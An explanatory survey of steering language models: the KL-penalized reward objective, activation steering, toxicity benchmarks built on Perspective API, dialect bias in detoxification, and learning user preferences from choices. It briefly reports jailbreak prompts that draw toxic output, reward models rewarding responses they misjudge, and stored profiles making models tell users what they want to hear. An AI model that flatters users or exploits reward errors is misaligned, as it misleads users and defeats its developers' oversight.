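# Steering language models to suit individual users and to reduce toxic output

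## How a model's output can be controlled, and why control has a cost

Controlled text generation means making a language model produce more or less of a chosen kind of text. Researchers call the property being controlled an attribute. Examples include politeness, brevity and toxicity (language that readers find rude, hateful or abusive). A company may want responses that suit each user's taste, and almost anyone who deploys a model wants it to produce less abuse. These two goals share most of their techniques and the same main difficulty. Control strong enough to change the attribute usually changes other things too, and some of these side effects make the text worse.

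### How a model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure draws one token and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the text before it.

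*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes how the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, works. Each token enters as a list of numbers, called its activation, and passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to the activation, and a small network then processes the activation further and adds its output. After the last layer, a matrix converts the activation into one score per vocabulary entry, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The numbers that the layers use for these computations, called weights, are fixed after training.

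Decoding, the choice of each token from these probabilities, already requires deciding what sort of text one wants. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia. A well-trained model assigns the highest probability to Canberra but some to Sydney, Melbourne and even Darwin, so random sampling sometimes produces the wrong city. Always taking the most likely token avoids that error but tends to produce repetitive text. Dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax adjusts sampling between these extremes.

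### Four places to intervene

A prompt adds tokens before the response, such as an instruction to be brief, and needs only the interface that every user has. Control at decoding changes the next-token probabilities before each token is sampled, so it needs access to those probabilities at every step. Activation steering adds a steering vector to the model's activations while it runs. Researchers usually compute this vector from contrasting examples, and adding it requires running the model on a machine one controls. Training changes the weights, which requires the model, training data and enough computing power.

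These routes are more closely related than they look. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that a typical step inside a layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant. Training changes the matrix and sometimes the constant, while a steering vector changes only the constant. For prompting, Zhu and Zhu prove that shifting the activation of one existing token can exactly reproduce an extra prompt token's effect on an attention head's output. The proof covers a single layer with the surrounding activations held fixed, under a condition on the head's matrices, and they do not extend it to a whole model. In practice, the routes differ most in who can use them and in how finely one can set the steering strength, the number that determines how hard to push. For example, a steering vector can be added at half strength, but it is much less clear how to apply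 an instruction at half strength.

### CTRL and PPLM

Two systems from 2019 illustrate the choice between changing a model's weights and leaving them alone. Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion weights, from scratch on 140 gigabytes of text. They put a control code in front of each training sequence to name its source, such as Wikipedia or a particular Reddit forum. The code could also carry more detail, such as the star rating of a product review. CTRL therefore learned p(x | c), the probability of a text x given its code c, whereas an ordinary model learns p(x). Given the opening "A knife", CTRL writes about screams and a spider under the horror code, and writes a customer's favorable review of kitchenware under the reviews code. Training took about two weeks on 256 processor cores, and the set of codes had to be ready before it began. Qian and Yan (2023), in *Language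 Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control*, give this expense as the reason later researchers looked for methods that leave the weights unchanged.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), published at the ICLR conference in 2020, introduced PPLM, a method that steers a language model without changing its weights. The team paired a 345-million-weight version of GPT-2, then a leading model, with a classifier that has about a thousand weights per attribute. At each token, the classifier estimates how likely the text is to show the attribute, and its gradient gives the direction in which a change to the activations would raise that estimate fastest. PPLM moves the stored activations of earlier tokens a few small steps in that direction, usually between three and ten, then recomputes the probabilities and samples. Setting the strength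 of these changes to zero gives the original GPT-2. To reduce toxicity, the team used a toxicity classifier (a model that scores how likely readers are to find a text abusive) and reversed the gradient. On prompts that an attack program had optimized to provoke racist output, the toxic share of samples fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. Results were more mixed on ordinary prompts consisting only of a group's name: the toxic share fell from 12% to 4% for "Jews" and from 10% to 6% for "Asians", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". Many later methods follow the same plan. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) lists several that reweight token probabilities or edit activations while keeping the model frozen.

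### The price of moving a model

Suppose a function r(x, y) scores each response y to a prompt x. For toxicity, r can be the negative of a toxicity classifier's score. For preferences, r usually comes from a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict how much a person would like a new response.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why it is a mistake to look for the model with the highest average reward. That model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text and produces nothing else. This collapse would happen even with a perfect reward, because it comes from the objective. Real rewards also have errors, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the few surviving responses may score well only because the reward model misjudges them.

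The usual remedy charges for departures from the original model. Write p for the original probabilities and q for the new ones. The KL divergence KL(q ‖ p) is the average, over responses drawn from q, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat, and it is zero only when nothing has changed. The goal is now to maximize

average reward − β × KL(q ‖ p),

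where β is the price per nat. Among all possible distributions over responses, one does best:

q*(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(s × r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here s = 1/β is the strength, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reproduces the proof. Substituting the formula into the objective shows that its value for any candidate q is β log Z(x) − β × KL(q ‖ q*). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when q equals q*, so q* maximizes the objective.

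The meaning of β varies between papers. Korbak and colleagues divide the reward by β, so a larger β weakens the reward's influence on the model, whereas *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) multiplies the reward by β, so a larger β strengthens it.

For example, a prompt might have three possible continuations: an insult with probability 0.5 and reward −1, and two harmless ones with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 and reward 0. At strength 2, the formula reduces the insult's weight to 0.5 × exp(−2), about 0.068, and leaves the harmless weights unchanged. Dividing each weight by their sum, about 0.568, gives the probabilities in the second row below.

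| Strength | Insult | Harmless, first | Harmless, second | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.528 | 0.352 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.589 | 0.393 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.599 | 0.399 | 0.68 |

Raising the strength s from 0 to 2 lowers the insult's probability by 0.381 and increases the KL divergence by 0.33 nats. Raising it from 2 to 4 adds nearly as much divergence, about 0.28 nats, but lowers the probability by only 0.101, so each unit of reduction takes roughly three times as much divergence as before. This pattern follows from the formula. As s rises, the average reward grows at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the steered model, and the KL divergence grows at s times that rate. At strength s, each further small gain in reward therefore adds s nats of divergence per unit of reward. Korbak and colleagues cite a similar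 result from a 2022 experiment, in which reward during training rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain took four times the divergence. They add that their theory does not yet explain why that particular curve appears.

The two harmless continuations keep their ratio of three to two because the formula scales both probabilities by the same factor. In the limit, the formula acts as a filter that discards the insult and samples again, and the resulting distribution diverges from the original by 0.69 nats.

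PPLM and related methods fit the same scheme. If the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability that the text has attribute a, then at strength 1 the formula becomes p(x) × p(a | x), which is the target Dathathri and colleagues chose. *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen, 2022) applies the formula to single tokens and raises the classifier's probability to a power, which is equivalent to the strength. Working token by token is a compromise, because the reward is meant for a finished response and the method has to estimate how the response will end.

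No practical method reaches the target distribution exactly. Training searches for weights whose distribution comes near it, decoding methods try to draw samples as if from it, and a steering vector can reach only the distributions that some shift of the activations produces. The formula for the target is still the right standard for judging these methods. Yang (2024) proves in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that any method with a comparable balance of reward against KL divergence must end up close to the optimal distribution. Korbak and colleagues separate the target from the method and conclude that when a steered model misbehaves, either the reward specified the wrong target or the method approximated the right one badly, and that these problems need different fixes.

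### Movement is not damage

KL divergence is easy to compute, but it measures how far the probabilities moved, not whether the change is harmful. If the two harmless continuations in the worked example receive the reward of −1 and the insult does not, with the strength still at 2, the insult's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.881. The KL divergence is again 0.33 nats, the same as when the insult was penalized.

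The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also matters. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, average over the original model's predictions rather than the steered model's. In the example, this convention would change 0.33 and 0.60 nats to 0.43 and 1.33, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Sadeghi and Becker allow every steering direction they test the same small KL divergence on neutral sentences, so that none can score better merely because it is applied more strongly. This is a sensible use of the measure, but they warn that equal divergence on neutral text need not mean equal disruption of the task of interest.

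Moving a model further also doesn't reliably increase the reward. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, steered a model with 1.2 billion weights on 100 prompts by shifting the activations just before the final scores. With no penalty on movement, the average reward was 9.31 and the KL divergence was 162 nats. With a penalty on shifts that disturb the probabilities, the reward was 9.60 and the divergence was 47.5 nats. The difference in reward is weak evidence because it is small compared with the spread between prompts, which is about 3 points, and because the same reward model both guided the steering and graded it. The drop in divergence, about 70%, is much more convincing. Part of the explanation is that two vectors of equal length can have very different effects. For example, a vector that raises every token's score by the same amount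 doesn't change the probabilities.

A steered model still needs to produce coherent, relevant text in the format the user asked for, whatever its slant. Xu and colleagues call this property utility. In their example of a request for a restaurant review, a hostile review and a glowing one have equal utility. A string of broken phrases with "wonderful" somewhere in the middle has almost none, though it might pass a crude test for positive tone. They find that stronger control lowers utility, whether it acts through the model's weights or through steering vectors.

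The common automatic check is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text; low values are a rough sign of fluency. When Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 toward positive or negative sentiment, perplexity hardly changed, from 42.1 to 41.8, but human ratings of fluency on a five-point scale dropped from 3.54 to 2.79. Generating several steered samples and keeping the best raised the rating to 3.29. In their test on topics, perplexity and the human ratings both got slightly worse. Perplexity alone would therefore have missed the larger loss of fluency, which occurred in the sentiment test. Other automatic scores also have limits. Entesari and colleagues measure repetition and the similarity between prompt and response, and state that neither shows that a response is accurate or that the model earned its reward legitimately.

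### One target or many

Steering for personal preference and steering to reduce toxicity can use the same formula, the same four places to intervene and the same tests for damage, but they differ in the reward, r. A developer normally chooses one reward for toxicity, trains one classifier and applies it to everybody, whereas each user in principle has a separate preference reward, which may change with the task or over time. Entesari and colleagues give this as a reason to steer a frozen model while it runs, since one set of trained weights cannot fit all of these rewards.

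A reward model trained on pooled judgments does not avoid the problem. Korbak and colleagues report that in two well-known projects of this kind, the people who compared responses agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. Some of that disagreement is surely carelessness, but some reflects differences in taste, and a pooled model averages over them. The alternative is to learn from the individual user, but one person will have supplied far less evidence than a labelled collection of toxic comments contains.

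Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, argue that what counts as harm or benefit depends on whom one asks, so choosing a single toxicity target means choosing whose judgment to follow. What counts as toxic can also change within a conversation. Qian and Yan consider a model that simply agrees with a user's remark. The reply contains no offensive words and is harmless after most remarks, but after a slur it endorses the slur. A toxicity classifier that reads only the reply will give it the same score in both cases, so the reward has to take the user's words into account as well.

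## Defining and measuring toxic output

To reduce toxicity, researchers first need a way to score it. For most of the past decade, they took both the definition and the scores from Perspective API, a free online classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Perspective gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. Perspective also scores narrower attributes, including insults, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity.

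### What the definition leaves out

The definition mostly concerns rudeness. A classifier built to detect rudeness may give a low score to a polite paragraph arguing that some ethnic group is by nature unfit to raise children. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on Perspective API in *Bye Bye Perspective API* and report that it systematically misses implicit hate speech, which a reader recognizes only with some background knowledge. Hostile writers can exploit this weakness. *Toxic Bias* (2023) cites work in which well-known antisemitic codes substantially lowered a message's score.

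Perspective also makes the opposite error of flagging text that isn't toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it flagged slurs that a group had reclaimed and replies that condemned hate speech. Both errors arise partly because the tool scores each text alone, with no information about who is speaking to whom.

The definition has internal problems too. It requires both rudeness and a tendency to drive people away, but Jigsaw's instructions let annotators label a comment toxic for either one. It is also doubtful that toxic comments generally drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, so toxicity evidently keeps some readers there longer.

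Some harms appear only across many texts. A model might make the doctor a man in nineteen stories out of twenty, for example, without any one story being toxic. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) set such statistical biases aside and warn that toxicity is only one of the harms a model can cause.

### RealToxicityPrompts

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard test. Its prompts come from 100,000 sentences on web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. Each prompt is the first half of a sentence, about 12 tokens long on average. About 22,000 prompts count as toxic because Perspective scores them at 0.5 or more, and about 77,000 count as non-toxic.

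The model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores each continuation without its prompt. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

Here is a made-up example with four prompts and five continuations each:

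| Prompt | Scores of the five continuations | Highest | At least one toxic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08, 0.15 | 0.62 | yes |
| B | 0.20, 0.31, 0.12, 0.44, 0.09 | 0.44 | no |
| C | 0.03, 0.06, 0.02, 0.10, 0.04 | 0.10 | no |
| D | 0.55, 0.71, 0.88, 0.35, 0.60 | 0.88 | yes |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.44 + 0.10 + 0.88) / 4 = 0.51, and the toxicity probability is 2/4, or 50%. Yet only five of the 20 continuations are toxic, and the average score is 0.275. Prompts A and D count equally toward the toxicity probability, although A produced one toxic continuation and D produced four.

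Both measures describe something near the worst case, and both rise with the number of continuations. If each continuation has a 1% chance of being toxic, whatever the prompt, the toxicity probability over 25 continuations is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. Scores from different numbers of continuations are therefore not comparable. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 per prompt for PPLM, the classifier-guided method from 2019, because each took 14 seconds. This makes PPLM look less toxic relative to methods scored on 25.

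In 2020, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48% on the non-toxic prompts. On the toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 88%. GPT-3, a far larger model, scored about the same. Some of the innocuous prompts that led every model to produce toxic text ended with an opening quotation mark or an unfinished phrase such as "full of".

The reliability of these numbers depends on Perspective. The team judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts by hand, and agreed with the tool on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts. Perspective was trained on people's comments on websites, so it wasn't built to score machine-written fragments. Welbl and colleagues add that 20 tokens can be too short to judge, and that cutting a word off partway can leave what looks like a swearword.

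Researchers still use the test. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), for example, combines 1,199 of the test's more challenging prompts with others from PolygloToxicityPrompts, a later collection of 425,000 prompts in 17 languages.

### Prompts from real conversations

People rarely ask chat models to complete half-sentences from Reddit, so *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) introduces a test, Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, drawn from a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. Luong, Le and colleagues ran a hate-speech classifier on the models' responses and kept the 6,571 prompts that had drawn a hateful one. Five open models then answered those prompts, and Perspective scored the answers on six attributes. The test combines the 1,000 prompts with the highest average ranking on each attribute, which come to 2,546 once duplicates are removed.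 Many are jailbreaks, prompts that users wrote to get around a model's safeguards.

These prompts elicit much more toxic output than those from ToxiGen, an earlier collection of machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. With the two sets matched for the toxicity of the prompts themselves, ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 24.4 out of 100 on the new set and 5.3 on ToxiGen, while the open model Orca2-7B averaged 41.8 and 8.3. Resistance to one jailbreak did not predict resistance to another. On one jailbreak template, ChatGPT scored 58.3 and Orca2-7B only 25.8, the reverse of their overall order.

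The team selected prompts that had already produced toxic text, so the average scores don't measure how often ordinary users encounter it. It also used five of the tested models to select the prompts, but not ChatGPT or Gemini Pro, so comparisons with those two are biased against the five. The test covers only the first exchange of each conversation.

### A measuring tool that changed without notice

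Jigsaw periodically retrained Perspective, which was reasonable because slang changes and classifiers have faults to fix, but users could not choose a version and often did not learn of an update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts data in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a 46% drop. Many of the changes were corrections. For example, a sentence introducing the Indonesian football club Semen Padang scored 0.87 in 2020 and 0.01 in 2023.

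Even when a toxicity scoring tool improves, its new scores can't be reliably compared with its old ones. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 models by toxicity using scores collected as each model was added. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs about six months after the benchmark began, 13 models' results changed and 24 models moved in the ranking. One rose from 35th place to 23rd.

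Two papers report different toxicity scores for DExperts, a method that steers decoding with two smaller models. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports an average maximum toxicity, also called expected maximum toxicity, of 0.314. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) lists the same method at 0.201. Both papers give its perplexity as 32.41. GeDi, in the middle row, is a competing method.

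| | Average maximum toxicity, 2021 | Same, 2023 | Toxicity probability, 2021 | Same, 2023 | Perplexity, 2021 | Same, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.384 | 52.0% | 25.7% | 25.45 | 11.31 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.242 | 21.7% | 5.5% | 60.03 | 60.03 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.201 | 12.8% | 2.1% | 32.41 | 32.41 |

Rescoring explains the gap in toxicity scores. Deng and Raffel state that they took the earlier results from Liu and colleagues but recomputed the toxicity scores with the May and June 2023 version of Perspective, because the tool changes over time. The perplexity matches because it was copied, so the evidence for rescoring is their statement rather than the match. The result for unsteered GPT-2 is less clear. Its perplexity also changed, which a new version of Perspective cannot cause, so part of the drop in its toxicity score may have another source.

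The new scores did not lower every result by the same proportion. In 2021 GeDi's toxicity probability was 1.7 times that of DExperts, and in 2023 it was 2.6 times. Deng and Raffel's table also mixes old and new scores. They acknowledge that they kept the older published values for two methods trained directly on Perspective's scores, so those two results are not directly comparable with the rest.

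### The closure of Perspective

Perspective will stop working after December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving to another one. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to grade or test language models, and 29 used it to filter their training text.

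Using Perspective both to filter training data and to evaluate the resulting model can be circular. If Perspective wrongly flags some kind of harmless text, filtering removes that text from the training data, the model learns not to produce it, and the model then gets a better Perspective score for avoiding it. Hartmann and colleagues give DExperts as an example, but it fits only loosely, because Liu and colleagues trained its two smaller models on comments that people had labelled for a Jigsaw competition, not on Perspective's scores. Liu and colleagues compared DExperts with a method that is a clearer example, which trained GPT-2 further on the 2% of web documents that Perspective scored as least toxic.

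After the closure, nobody will be able to score a new model's output on the same scale as earlier results, or check those results. Hartmann and colleagues advise researchers to archive their scores now, along with the date, the threshold and, where known, the version. They have released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, intended only as a fixed reference for historical comparison. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers whose versions stay available and whose scores have been checked against observed frequencies.

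None of the existing replacements satisfies them. Detoxify, the most widely used open one, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free but closed, and OpenAI can change the underlying model without renaming it, which is the kind of change that first caused problems with Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that judge a text against a written policy. This lets users state their own definition of harm, but two studies with differently worded policies measure different things.

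Other researchers use a general language model to judge toxicity. *TriEval* (2026) does so because Perspective's scores change between versions, and it borrows from ToxiGen's design to test for subtler hostility than RealToxicityPrompts can detect. A model that can follow an argument should in principle be better at recognizing hate expressed in polite language. Using a model as judge prevents scores from drifting only if that model stays fixed, and Hartmann and colleagues ask anyone who uses one to publish its settings and instructions.

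### When readers disagree with the classifier

Even a classifier that never changes becomes less informative as models improve. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind showed this in 2021 with a model of 1.4 billion weights. They reduced its toxicity in three ways: removing documents with high Perspective scores from the training data, generating up to four responses and keeping one that a separate classifier rated harmless, and applying PPLM. On non-toxic prompts, the strictest training filter lowered the model's toxicity probability from 44% to 17%, and adding the check on responses lowered it to 1%.

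At least three human annotators then rated each of 300 continuations per setting. The sample deliberately included extra continuations with high Perspective scores, and the averages were corrected for this. The ratings confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity overall. But the annotators judged that most continuations still scoring above 0.75 after strong detoxification were not toxic. Of the continuations from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

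When toxic text is rare, a larger share of a classifier's flags are wrong. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 200 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 160 of those and 40 harmless ones, so four in five flags are right. If steering leaves only 10 toxic texts, it flags 8 of them and about 50 harmless ones, so about six in seven flags are wrong. At that point, lowering the toxicity score further mostly teaches the model to avoid harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

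The human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Agreement between annotators was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The annotators noticed little loss of quality, with grammar, clarity and consistency with the prompt changing by at most 4%. But the model trained with the strictest filter, which discarded 78% of the training documents, predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

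### Dialect and mentions of minorities

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, examined whose language that loss affects. They applied four detoxification methods to a medium-sized GPT-2 and measured its perplexity on three sets of harmless tweets. One set was in African American English, another had the same content in what the team calls White-Aligned English, and a third mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Under PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities.

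The gap between dialects also widened as the team raised the steering strength. Unsteered GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. At GeDi's strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. That figure reflects GeDi pushed to its limit more than normal use. But crowdworkers found the same pattern in actual output. They compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those of the original GPT-2, and rated the detoxified models lower on fluency, style and relevance when the prompt was in African American English.

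Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments from which all four methods learn. Annotators who do not know the dialect mistake it for abuse, and because much real abuse targets minorities, the methods learn to associate the names of those groups with toxicity. Some of the general loss in quality arises because the methods learned from website comments but were tested on tweets. Welbl and colleagues found a similar disparity in their own model, and also found that automatic scores can exaggerate differences in toxicity between dialects. After detoxification, Perspective still gave a higher average toxicity probability after African American prompts than after White-Aligned ones (22% against 14%), while human raters found similar, very low levels for both.

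Recent work suggests that the bias in classifiers persists. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, and found that on average it scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English. The ratio was 8.8 for the category "identity hate". Better labelling might help. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its probable dialect.

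Newer language models also show a bias against the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six open chat models it tested, with 14 to 70 billion weights, favored standard American continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered the bias most strongly. The experiment does not show that detoxification caused the bias, and the training data likely contributed. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites findings that automatic filters for quality and toxicity disproportionately remove text in the dialect, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major collections. It also cites evidence that reward models tend to score such text lower, so the bias can enter again when developers train a model on preferences.

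### How often current models produce toxic text

Toxic responses are now rare without provocation. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) ran the first 1,000 prompts of RealToxicityPrompts 100 times each through the open model OLMo, and a classifier marked 0.6% of the responses as toxic. Over 25 continuations, that rate gives a toxicity probability of at most 14%. GPT-2's toxicity probability of 48% on non-toxic prompts means that at least 2.6% of its continuations were toxic. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and the mix of prompts differ, but it is believable that OLMo produces toxic text less often than GPT-2.

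Models produce more toxic output when provoked, especially base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. On toxic prompts, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found a toxicity probability of 98.4% for the base model Gemma 7B and similar figures for other base models. Versions trained to follow instructions did consistently better, but such models can still often produce toxic text. Using ToxiGen prompts as a stress test, *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) found that four small chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families gave toxic responses between 33.7% and 39.5% of the time.

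Later training can undo some of the reduction in toxicity. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared open chat models with versions trained further to reason step by step, using about 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The chat models averaged a Perspective score of 17.7 out of 100. Versions trained on written-out examples of reasoning averaged 41.9, and versions trained by rewarding good reasoning averaged 31.4. An instruction not to produce toxic text lowered the chat models' average to 13.5, but the versions trained on examples still averaged 40.9. The scores cover only the final answers a user would see.

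All of these figures come from open models, most of them small. Company reports on the large commercial chat models contain little comparable data. Kini and colleagues reviewed the reports on OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded, and found tests of safety and bias but no separate measurement of toxicity.

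## Learning a user's preferences and stating them in the prompt

A reward for one person's preferences has to come from what that person reveals, which at first is almost nothing. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that an assistant that offers help unprompted must start acting before it has any history with its user, when mistakes can be especially damaging to trust. Once a developer has some estimate of a user's tastes, the simplest way to use it is to write it into the prompt as an instruction.

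### What users reveal about their tastes

A menu setting is the clearest evidence of a user's preferences. Someone who sets ChatGPT's warmth to "Less" wants a cooler tone. But a menu covers only the attributes the company chose to list, and the same setting applies whether the user asks about taxes or a breakup. Xuan and colleagues describe preferences that a style menu would miss, such as when an assistant may interrupt and what it may do without asking.

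Users can also describe what they want in their own words, including when a preference applies. But they tend to do so in general terms, before they have seen the responses they will judge. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) lets researchers compare what people say they want with how they rate actual responses. The team recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, who first wrote instructions for an ideal AI model and rated the importance of attributes such as factuality and creativity. The team then asked each participant to have six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial.

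Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. Afterwards, participants rated how well that model had done on the attributes from the survey, and how much each attribute had mattered to their choice. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, each linked to the profile of the person who rated it.

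The importance people gave an attribute in the survey correlated only weakly with their ratings of it after a conversation. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the subjects of the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain the weak correlation, so it doesn't prove that people misjudge their own tastes. Someone who values creativity in general may have no use for it when asking about immigration law. People's survey answers were also often too similar to be useful for personalization. Average importance ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little spread, so asking for accurate answers barely distinguishes one user from another.

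PRISM's participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The team also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not influence the ratings. As a result, the data contain little about how long users want answers to be, which is one of the most common differences in taste.

A user can choose between two responses in a few seconds, and the choice concerns real text, but it doesn't come with a reason. If one response is shorter, friendlier and more accurate than the other, the choice alone doesn't show which difference mattered or whether the user liked either response. Ratings like PRISM's do show whether the user liked a response, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that ratings take more mental effort, which adds noise, and are harder to compare between people.

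Edits are more specific, since they mark the passage the user objected to and supply a replacement. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) calls them a natural kind of feedback and presents its work as the start of a theory of learning from them. The user presumably prefers the edited draft to the original, and the model can learn to imitate it. The amount of editing is a rough measure of how bad the first draft was. However, some edits correct facts rather than reflect taste, and a user may leave a draft unedited only because they are in a hurry.

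Preferences can also depend on the task. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) tested this with writing assignments in which the user's preference varied with the source of the document, which the assistant did not know. GPT-4 played the user and edited a draft only when the draft failed to meet the hidden preference. Its edits were cleaner evidence than real edits would be, because a real user in a hurry might accept a bad draft. Researchers have also derived steering vectors from users' requests for revisions.

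Past conversations provide the most material and require no extra effort from the user, but they are the hardest to interpret because a system has to guess which remarks reflect a lasting preference. A person who asked for one-line answers while rushing to catch a train may want full explanations the next day. Stored profiles can also do harm, for example by making a model more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

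### From choices to a taste profile

Choices between two responses are the easiest of these sources to turn into numbers. Suppose each response y has measurable features x₁(y), x₂(y) and so on, such as its length and whether it contains a table. A user's utility, the personal version of the reward, is a weighted sum of the features:

U(y) = w₁x₁(y) + w₂x₂(y) + …

The weights w are the user's taste profile. The chance that the user prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference in utility:

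P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train ordinary reward models. A difference of 0 logits gives a 50% chance, 1 logit gives 73% and 2 logits give 88%.

After each choice, a simple learning rule changes every weight by

step size × (1 − predicted chance of the response the user chose) × (feature of the chosen response − feature of the rejected one).

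The profile therefore barely changes after an expected choice and changes more after a surprising one. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) used a large set of votes to estimate average weights of 0.39 for each standard deviation of length and 0.16 for the presence of a table. These averages can serve as realistic starting weights. Suppose a new user sees a short response with a table and a long response without one, and chooses the short one.

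| Feature | Chosen response | Rejected response | Difference | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (standard deviations from average) | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Table | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Before the choice, the difference in utility was 0.39 × (−2) + 0.16 × 1 = −0.62, so the predicted chance of this choice was 35%. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on length changes by 0.1 × 0.65 × (−2) = −0.13, and the weight on tables by 0.1 × 0.65 × 1 = +0.065. If the same pair appeared again, the predicted chance of the same choice would be 43%.

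The user may have chosen the response for its brevity, its table or both, and the rule credits both. A further comparison between two equally long responses, only one with a table, would help separate these reasons because it would leave the weight on length unchanged.

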